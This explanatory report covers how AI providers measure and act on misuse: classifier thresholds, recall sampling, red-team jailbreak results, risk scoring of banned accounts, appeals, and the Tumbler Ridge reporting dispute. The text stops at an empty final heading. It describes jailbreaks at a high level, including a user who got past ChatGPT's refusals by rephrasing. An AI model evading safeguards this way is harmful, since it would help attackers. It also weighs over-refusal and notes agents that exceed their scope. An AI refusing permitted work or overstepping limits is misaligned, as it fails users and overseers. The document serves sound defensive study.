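Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from helping someone build a biological weapon, but the same reasoning supports a very low threshold. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are very likely harmless but that it blocks as a precaution. It set a very wide margin for biology at Fable 5's launch because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. False alarms also inconvenienced users less than outright refusals would have, since blocked users got an answer from a weaker model.

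A more capable model can justify a wider margin. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, because Anthropic had also updated the safeguards.

The threshold can also differ between accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company considers higher risk, in which the model refuses more requests that could serve good or bad purposes. This works partly because abuse is more common among these accounts. If 5% of accounts in a high-risk group are abusive, the test with 8% precision on the whole platform has 98% precision in that group.

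A platform should check any threshold on its own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three systems to a 0.1% flag rate on the public WildChat conversations, but the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic. Drift can change these rates later.

### Sampling traffic that nobody flagged

A platform can't calculate recall from its alerts alone, because recall also depends on the misuse that raised no alert. The most direct way to estimate the amount of missed misuse is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

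Finding nothing in the sample doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

highest plausible share of harmful conversations ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no violations in 3,000 unflagged conversations, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Among 10 million unflagged conversations, that would be 10,000 missed violations. If the platform's detectors had caught 2,000 others, their recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

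Narrowing that range to at most 100 violations in 10 million conversations would require reviewers to read 300,000 conversations and find no violations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with a share of up to 0.125%.

The platform can find more missed violations with the same review effort by sampling more heavily where misuse is likely. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and reviewers find 20 violations in a sample of 1,000 of them. That suggests about 2,000 missed violations in this group, a good reason to consider lowering the threshold. The platform still needs a sample from the other 9.9 million, because a new kind of misuse may score close to zero.

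Using a model to label the sample is much cheaper, but its false positives can outnumber the real cases in a rare category. To forecast how its GPT-5.6 Sol model would behave, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. Based on automated labels, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. If the labelling model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 false positives per 100,000, more than the entire estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. People should therefore check the replies that the labelling model flags as violations, along with some that it doesn't.

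The sample also left out conversations that weren't purely text and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Misuse could be more common in the data left out.

### Planting test accounts

A platform can also create accounts that imitate misuse and count how many its detectors find. The analysts on duty shouldn't know which accounts are tests, or they may look harder than usual. If the platform creates 50 of these accounts and detects 40, its recall on that kind of misuse is about 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%.

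Planted accounts test the whole process, including whether a reviewer makes the right decision. But they measure recall only on the kinds of misuse the testers thought of, and the estimate will be too high if the testers copy old cases that the classifier has learned from.

The success rate of attackers who adapt is harder to express as a single percentage. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against Cunningham and colleagues' newest system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Dividing one by 198,000 doesn't give the chance that a new jailbreak will succeed, because most of the attempts were steps in a search, and anyone who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. The time the successful tester needed, 30 hours, is more informative than that ratio. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity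 tasks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours, although it could see the monitor's reasoning and decisions in real time, which outside attackers can't.

### Comparing independent detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Platforms can do the same with abusive accounts:

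estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

Suppose detector A finds 80 abusive accounts, detector B finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. B found half of A's accounts, so its recall is probably about 50%, and its 60 accounts suggest a total of 120. Together the detectors found 100 different accounts, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Reviewers should first confirm that the accounts are abusive, because false positives that appear on only one list would inflate the estimate.

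The method fails badly when detectors share errors, as OpenAI's cybersecurity figures for GPT-5.6 show. Out of every 100 harmful conversations, the two checks would find 74.9 and 79.8, with an overlap of 74.1, for a combined 80.6. The formula would estimate the total at 80.7, leaving almost none missed, when the two checks together would miss 19.4.

Detectors should therefore start from different kinds of evidence. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account used for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The account logged in through proxies it shared with a group of accounts the company had already banned. Investigators who follow such links can find accounts whose conversations wouldn't set off a text classifier.

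### Measuring the time to detection

Once a platform has confirmed a case, it can search its records for the first harmful request and measure how long detection took. The average delay gives a rough estimate of how much misuse is going on undetected:

undetected campaigns at any time ≈ new campaigns per week × average weeks to detection

If ten campaigns start every week and run for an average of four weeks before the platform notices them, about 40 are running undetected at any time. This is probably an underestimate, because the average leaves out campaigns that the platform never finds. Short retention periods also make detection delays look shorter than they are. If a platform keeps text for 30 days, a campaign that began three months ago may appear to have started last month.

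The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the harm happens. In one case in Anthropic's report, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, the attackers went from a stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A weekly search might be adequate for a slow research project, but it would come far too late for the three-hour break-in.

### What companies have published

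OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed figures. The table covers biology and cybersecurity tests on models released between late 2025 and September 2026:

| What was tested | Harmful requests handled safely or flagged | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's own refusals, severe biology requests | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals, severe biology requests | 94.3% | 1.1% |
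| GPT-6 Astra's own refusals, severe biology requests | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, SecureBio's test | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, SecureBio's test | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% on OpenAI's test but 66.2% on one by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, even though the second included extra safeguards. The tests use different requests and scoring. OpenAI counts a response as safe if its policy allows it, while SecureBio counts whether the system refused or avoided the question. Readers can therefore compare different models' scores on the same test, but not scores from the two tests.

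SecureBio's results also show a trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's for harmful requests and 3.7 points higher for harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped. That could be acceptable for preventing weapons research but far too many for preventing homework cheating. The real ratio may be lower, since tests often use harmless requests that are unusually hard to judge.

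The figures for the monitor don't include a false positive rate, so they don't show how much false alarms burden reviewers or users. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult by combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations and synthetic examples, so recall on typical misuse may be higher than in the test. But the test can't include forms of misuse that nobody has found or imagined.

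Anthropic's published figures have the opposite gap. Cunningham and colleagues' flag rate of 0.05% covers everything the system would have blocked, including real misuse, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure recall on live traffic. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards switched users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure also includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many messages.

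Results also depend on how hard the testers try. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers did not try to get around them. When automated attackers had 400 turns and could go back after each block, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple.

These rates don't apply to traffic the classifiers never check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month gap in coverage. If a classifier with 95% recall checks only 90% of traffic, and misuse is spread evenly across that traffic, the platform catches about 86% of misuse.

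### The biological cases that classifiers didn't stop

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The classifiers' part in them varied:

| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked all the exchanges linked to the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher off the stronger models, but the work continued on the weakest ones |
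| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Did not block it |
| Collection and design of venom molecules | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesign of toxins | Left the work largely unimpeded |

The orthopoxvirus application is the clearest case of work that the classifiers let through. A customer of an access reseller used Opus 5 to draft the whole application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. Anthropic explains that the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or enhance its defences. The report describes what the classifiers blocked, so one of them may have flagged the work without stopping it.

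Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and it behaved as designed in the venom and toxin cases. The users were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines. A test based on the classifier's own rules wouldn't count either case as a miss, so its measured recall could be 100% while research that worries the company continues. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably judge intent in such work and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

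The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models provided limited help, mostly clerical. A platform that measured recall only on its best-protected models would have missed this project.

Blocking the chikungunya requests didn't end that research either. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the operator of the service behind them returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's written results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

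Some of the five cases may not have been misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. This uncertainty makes both recall and precision harder to define.

### Why threat reports can't show a detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many cases occurred, but a threat report contains only those the company caught. A platform that found 50 of 60 cases could publish the same report as one that found 50 of 5,000. If next year's report has twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

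The cases in a company's report may not be typical even of those it caught. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel ones for its report. It also studied a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts can show how banned users behaved, but not how many similar users escaped notice, because the set includes only users Anthropic caught.

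Careless users are probably overrepresented in such collections, because people who state a harmful purpose are easier to find. The collections also depend on what the company chooses to investigate. Anthropic found several of its weapons cases through investigations aimed at weapons development, so a company that ran no such investigations would have had fewer to report.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because it chose this activity for its links to those institutions, nobody can extrapolate the result to the whole platform. If Anthropic reviewed a random sample of unflagged traffic and published the sample's size and the number of violations found, outsiders could estimate much more accurately how much the company misses.

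## Reviewing flagged accounts and deciding what to do

Suppose a monitor flags an account whose coding agent has scanned a company's network, found passwords on one server and used them to log in to three others. The user may be an intruder, or the company may have hired them to test its defences. The platform has to decide how soon to review the account and what to do about it, and an innocent user needs a way to contest the decision.

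### Ranking alerts by risk

A review team rarely has time to read every alert on the day it arrives, so it needs a way to rank them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a score that Anthropic developed to compare cases of cyber misuse. The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and combines three signals:

- the threat profile of the person or group behind the account
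- how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for
- the impact, whether observed or potential.

ARiES adds the signals, whereas security teams more often multiply (risk = threat × vulnerability × impact). Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any required element is missing. In a review queue, though, a score of zero for one element may only mean that nobody has found the evidence yet.

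Guru and colleagues give two examples. A novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Someone else clearly intends harm and has built working malware, but there is no sign that they have used it. Multiplication would score both cases as zero. The numbers below are invented, with each signal running from 0 to 1 and counting for a third of the total:

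| Case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Moderate signs of all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

Adding the three signals keeps the first two cases visible but gives the first and third the same score, even though they need different responses. The novice's case mostly calls for better safeguards, while the third calls for a closer look at the user, so reviewers should see the individual signals as well as the total. Guru and colleagues also point out that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

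Guru and colleagues applied ARiES to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

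Technical skill and the number of different techniques used were weak guides to an account's risk score, though analysts often use them to judge an attacker. Skill had a correlation of r = 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of r = 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, while the group behind the 2025 spying campaign against about thirty targets used 30 and scored the maximum of 100. That group stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and carried them out largely by itself.

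The best single marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used the model for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The agent in the opening example also did this, so that alert belongs near the top of the queue. But the scoring gives heavy weight to activities such as lateral movement, which explains part of the higher average. The study also doesn't compare the scores with the harm that followed.

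ARiES doesn't measure urgency either. An attack in progress with a score of 60 should usually come before a finished one with a score of 80, because the reviewer can still stop it. A simple solution is to put alerts about harm that may be under way in one queue and all other alerts in a second, then rank each queue by risk.

### What a reviewer needs to see

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess it again using structured criteria.

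For the account with the network logins, a useful case file would contain:

- **The reason for the flag.** This includes the detector, its version, its score and the passage that triggered it.
- **Both sides of the conversation.** A user's request reads very differently depending on whether the model refused it, answered it or suggested the idea in the first place.
- **What the agent did.** The log of tool calls shows whether the logins succeeded and what the agent copied.
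- **The account's history.** Earlier flags matter, and so do earlier flags that a reviewer dismissed.
- **Linked accounts.** The reviewer needs to know whether the link is a shared payment card or only a shared network address.
- **Evidence of a legitimate purpose.** Here, that might be a security firm's business account, a written scope for the test, or a target that belongs to the customer.

The last item is easy to leave out because the detector was built to look for harm. A reviewer who sees only the suspicious passages will tend to agree with the detector. The platform can reduce this risk by mixing some unflagged accounts into the queue and checking how often reviewers find violations in them.

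The file should also separate what the log records from what the reviewer infers. For example, somebody else can check that the agent logged in to three servers, but the reviewer's conclusion that the user is an intruder may change when the customer produces a contract.

For decisions that are hard to undo, a second reviewer should read the file without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two often disagree about the same kind of case, the written rules are probably unclear. Rules about who may open conversations limit what goes into the file, so a reviewer may need to request more text.

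### Choosing a response

A platform has many options between ignoring an alert and closing an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination among the company's responses, and says the choice depends on factors such as the law, the severity of the violation and past violations. These are the main options for a platform, roughly in order of severity:

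| Response | When it fits | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first or minor violation | Small, but a warning also alerts a real attacker |
| Closer monitoring | Weak evidence that may soon become clearer | Some loss of privacy |
| Less capable model | Requests that could serve good or bad purposes | Worse answers for honest work |
| Identity check | Doubt about who is using the account | Some honest people can't or won't provide documents |
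| Suspension | Harm that may be under way | Work stops until the review ends |
| Ban | Strong evidence of a serious or repeated violation | Lasting loss of the service |
| Report to police | A credible, imminent danger to other people | A police visit or an arrest |

Closer monitoring can involve the model as well as staff. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that help the model detect signs of risk that emerge over time. When it does, a more careful answer may be enough, without action against the account.

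Giving the user a less capable model works better if the user knows about it. Someone who doesn't know may rely on a weaker answer and has no reason to report a mistake. After drawing criticism for silently downgrading requests, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

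According to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, Anthropic has also begun checking identities for a few uses and might ask people to verify themselves when they try to use certain capabilities. These checks make it harder to return after a ban, but they don't reveal what a person intends to do, so they would help little with someone who misuses the service under their own name.

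When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. That makes the evidence for each link between accounts as important as the evidence for the violation. If the platform mistakenly links two colleagues' accounts as belonging to one person, it will ban both colleagues for what one did.

### Acting fast or waiting

Speed matters most when the harm is still happening. The attackers in Anthropic's September report took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a next-day review would have been too late to stop them. Waiting can also give an attacker time to move to another account with what they have learned.

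The case for caution is that reviewers often see only part of what happened, and a wrong decision can stop a person's work, or a whole company's if its employees share an account. Acting immediately can also keep investigators from finding linked accounts, because the people running them may abandon them all after the first ban.

A platform can compare responses by asking how sure it needs to be before using each one. Let p be the chance that the account is abusive, H the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the response to an innocent user. Acting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

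p > C ÷ (C + H)

In the network login example, suppose that suspending the account for two hours would cost an honest tester $500 and save a real intruder's victim $50,000. The break-even chance that the user is an intruder is 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%, so the platform should suspend the account even on quite weak evidence. A ban requires much stronger evidence because the suspension has already stopped the logins, so a ban would prevent only later harm, say $10,000 worth. If a ban would cost an honest tester's business $50,000, the platform should be at least 83% sure that the user is an intruder before imposing one.

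It is therefore sensible to suspend the account quickly, review it quickly and take longer to decide on a ban. This works only if someone is available to finish the review, because a temporary suspension that waits three weeks for review harms an innocent customer almost as much as a ban.

### Disputed flags and verified access

Security researchers are especially likely to be flagged by mistake because they ask for many of the same things as attackers. In October 2026, a researcher who posts as log4j reported getting an email from OpenAI that said it had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been writing about gaining administrator control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected. They denied using OpenAI's service to look for or exploit vulnerabilities.

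By 28 October, OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity led to the flag, so outsiders can't tell whether the company made a mistake. The case does show a problem with notices that give only a category. A person accused of "cyber abuse" may have to guess which of several hundred conversations to explain. A notice that gave the date and the type of request, such as "writing code to exploit a device on 12 October", would let an innocent user respond without revealing much about how the detector works.

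Verified-access programmes are meant to settle some of these questions before an account is flagged. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale, in real time. Attackers and defenders both do some higher-risk work, and Guru and colleagues explain that the company's Cyber Verification Program lets people working in defence continue to use the models for it.

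Verification helps reviewers judge how likely a flagged user is to be malicious. Suppose that among people who ask for help exploiting a server, one in 20 unverified users is an attacker, but only one in 2,000 verified users is. The same flag might then justify suspending an unverified user but only phoning a verified one.

The programme can't remove all mistakes. A hobbyist who takes apart their own television may have no employer to vouch for them, and may not think they need special access. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves, so a platform should keep monitoring them for sudden changes, such as a new location or a target outside the customer's stated work. It should also recheck approvals from time to time, because people change jobs.

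For the account in the opening example, the reviewer might find that the user works for a verified security firm and that the client's servers are on the list the firm supplied. The reviewer could then restore access and record the reason, so that the next shift doesn't suspend the account again for the same test. If one of the three servers wasn't on the list, the reviewer should ask about it, because the tester may have made a mistake or the agent may have gone further than anyone intended.

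### Appeals

An appeal lets the user supply facts that the platform couldn't see. OpenAI says that it may notify users of the details of its decision and the reasons for it, and that it may reassess a case if it receives new information. Because it doesn't commit to explaining its decisions, it can ban users with little explanation, and those bans are the hardest to appeal.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* page of August 2025 and the July 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* with those that the company published for the second half of 2025:

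| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to reverse bans. The totals aren't enough to tell which. They also include bans for every reason, such as use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so they aren't a count of dangerous users.

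The share of bans overturned, about 0.4% in early 2026, doesn't measure how often the company was wrong, because more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal. Assuming the company decided every appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in six months if none of the unappealed bans were mistaken, and about 1.2 million if they were mistaken as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million because innocent users have more reason to appeal, although some will just open an account elsewhere.

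A platform could narrow the range by having fresh reviewers reconsider a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If they overturned 20 out of 1,000, the platform could estimate that about 2% of these bans were wrong. The same approach would work for alerts that reviewers dismissed.

Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should handle the appeal and have access to the whole case file. Successful appeals can also help improve the detector, because they provide examples of harmless accounts that looked harmful. The team should check these accounts before adding them to the training data, because attackers also appeal and may succeed.

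OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals, so the same comparison isn't possible for ChatGPT.

### Tumbler Ridge

A platform can reverse a mistaken account ban but not a mistaken report to the police. OpenAI says it contacts the police if a user's conversations suggest a credible and immediate danger to other people. Its decision not to do so in one 2025 case led to the best-known dispute over the review of flagged accounts.

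In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned the account and didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

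O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Human reviewers had considered referring the account to police, but from what they could see in June, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. British Columbia gives a different account in a later lawsuit. According to Diario Las Américas' *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, the province claims that the review team recommended notifying the RCMP and management refused.

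#### The second account

Soon after the ban, the teenager logged in with a second account and used ChatGPT for about eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which drew on material from her chat history and three sources. She told ChatGPT about the ban and continued to discuss firearms, explosives and mass killings. The model sometimes refused, but she got past some refusals by repeating or changing her requests.

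OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. The name was apparently enough to find the account, so the information needed to link the two accounts may have been available earlier.

The conversations might also have linked the accounts. Many people mention a ban innocently, usually to complain about it, but an account that describes a previous ban for violent content and then repeatedly returns to the same subject deserves human review. Once a reviewer had connected the accounts, months of further conversations would have been much stronger evidence than the first account alone.

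#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter described several changes, some of which OpenAI had begun before the shooting. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. The company also made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, the means and the timing in a conversation. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

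When platforms lower the threshold for a police report, it makes sense to review old decisions under the new rules, just as they usually rescore old conversations after updating a classifier. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with experts on its criteria "several months" earlier. If the new rules were in use before February, applying them to recent bans for violence might have brought this case up again. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from the office of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

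The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban and regular checks of the thresholds for its automated systems. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The Next Web (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

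On 30 October, OpenAI announced further measures, which Rijo described in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a conversation with someone who remains fixated on hurting another person. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

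#### What Canada has done

The federal government first asked for information. Solomon said in Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (30 April 2026) that the government didn't understand how OpenAI's enforcement threshold worked and needed the details before regulating. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was negotiating access to OpenAI's safety protocols at the time. By late September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but the institute had not finished its review and the minister's office said it was too early to call the company's changes sufficient.

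On 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital safety regulator and require AI chatbot services to intervene in crises, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Eby had asked for a federal law setting a mandatory reporting threshold for every AI company. Critics fear that legal penalties will lead companies to report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, combined with fines of up to 3% of global revenue, give companies a strong reason to be overcautious.

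British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, joining more than 30 suits by survivors and families. The province wants money to rebuild, including for a new school, and a court order that would change how OpenAI detects and reports dangerous conversations. OpenAI denies the allegations in the families' suits. A few days later, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more clearly accountable.

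The public still knows little about the original review. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It is hard to judge whether the reviewers misapplied a reasonable rule or followed a bad one until a court or an investigator publishes what they saw.

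It is also unclear whether a call would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns. Diario Las Américas notes that they had once removed guns and later returned them to their lawful owner. The main weapon used at the school had never been in police possession. Still, a report in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, would have given officers who knew the household a new and specific reason for concern.

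### How readily to call the police

Supporters of a lower threshold can point to cases where a report seems to have worked. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company informed the FBI. A court sentenced the man to eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. The decision to report him was easier than most because his messages named a real person and detailed what he planned to do to her.

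Credible threats are hard to identify because people also write violent fiction, vent their anger and ask about crimes in the news. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports that Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Barez thinks platforms can identify a credible threat only from patterns across several sessions. This supports using monitors that read an account's history, but platforms would then have to examine more of what innocent people write.

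Some people compare AI companies with therapists, who may have a legal duty to warn a potential victim. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University objects that AI companies lack the training, licences and strict legal standards that therapists have for assessing threats. Sharma also warns that biased detectors could flag members of minority groups more often. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder says current law doesn't treat a chatbot's relationship with a user like a therapist's with a patient, which makes it hard to hold a company liable for failing to call the police.

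People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about their worst thoughts, including some who would have accepted help. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, didn't refer self-harm cases to the police. The company has since developed ways to involve someone other than the police. It may notify a parent if reviewers see signs that a teenager is in acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact.

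An independent body could make some of these decisions instead of the companies. It might receive a file without the user's name, assess the threat and ask for the user's identity only if the danger seemed real. It would need staff at all hours to be useful in an emergency, and companies would still have to decide which cases to send.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo notes that the company didn't disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. A more useful report would also include the number of referrals the police judged unfounded and the number of people OpenAI's reviewers considered reporting but didn't.

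One of the two cases OpenAI cited to support its referrals remains in dispute. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't check whether he was describing a plan, responding to the model's suggestions or taking part in a story.

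## Protecting users' privacy while monitoring

Reviewers can read months of an account's history only if the platform has kept it, and nobody knows in advance which accounts will need review. The platform therefore has to store everyone's conversations for a while, including those in which people describe an illness, paste in a client's contract or ask how to leave a violent partner.

### The arguments for and against broad monitoring

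The best argument for monitoring is that it can protect privacy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. The people whose data those organisations hold can't defend themselves, and the AI company may be the first with enough information to notice the attack.

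A longer record can also help someone under suspicion. The security tester whose agent logged in to three servers is easier to clear if reviewers can see months of similar work for other clients. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that context from several interactions helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse.

The best argument against storing conversations is that almost all users have done nothing wrong. If 100 accounts in a million are abusive, the platform keeps the records of 9,999 innocent accounts for each abusive one. Anyone who breaks into the store can take all of these records. Courts can also stop a platform from deleting conversations. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

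Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with civil liberties, and that some users may find its existence invasive. A person who feels watched may decide not to ask about an illness, and the usage data would not show that they had held back.

The case for storing data is also vague about how long to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic says it needs data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not argue that the period has to be 30 days.

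Software that compares conversations provides most of the benefit of monitoring, while the harm comes mainly from people who read, leak or steal them. A platform can therefore reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by limiting who can read the conversations and how long it keeps them.

### What the main providers keep

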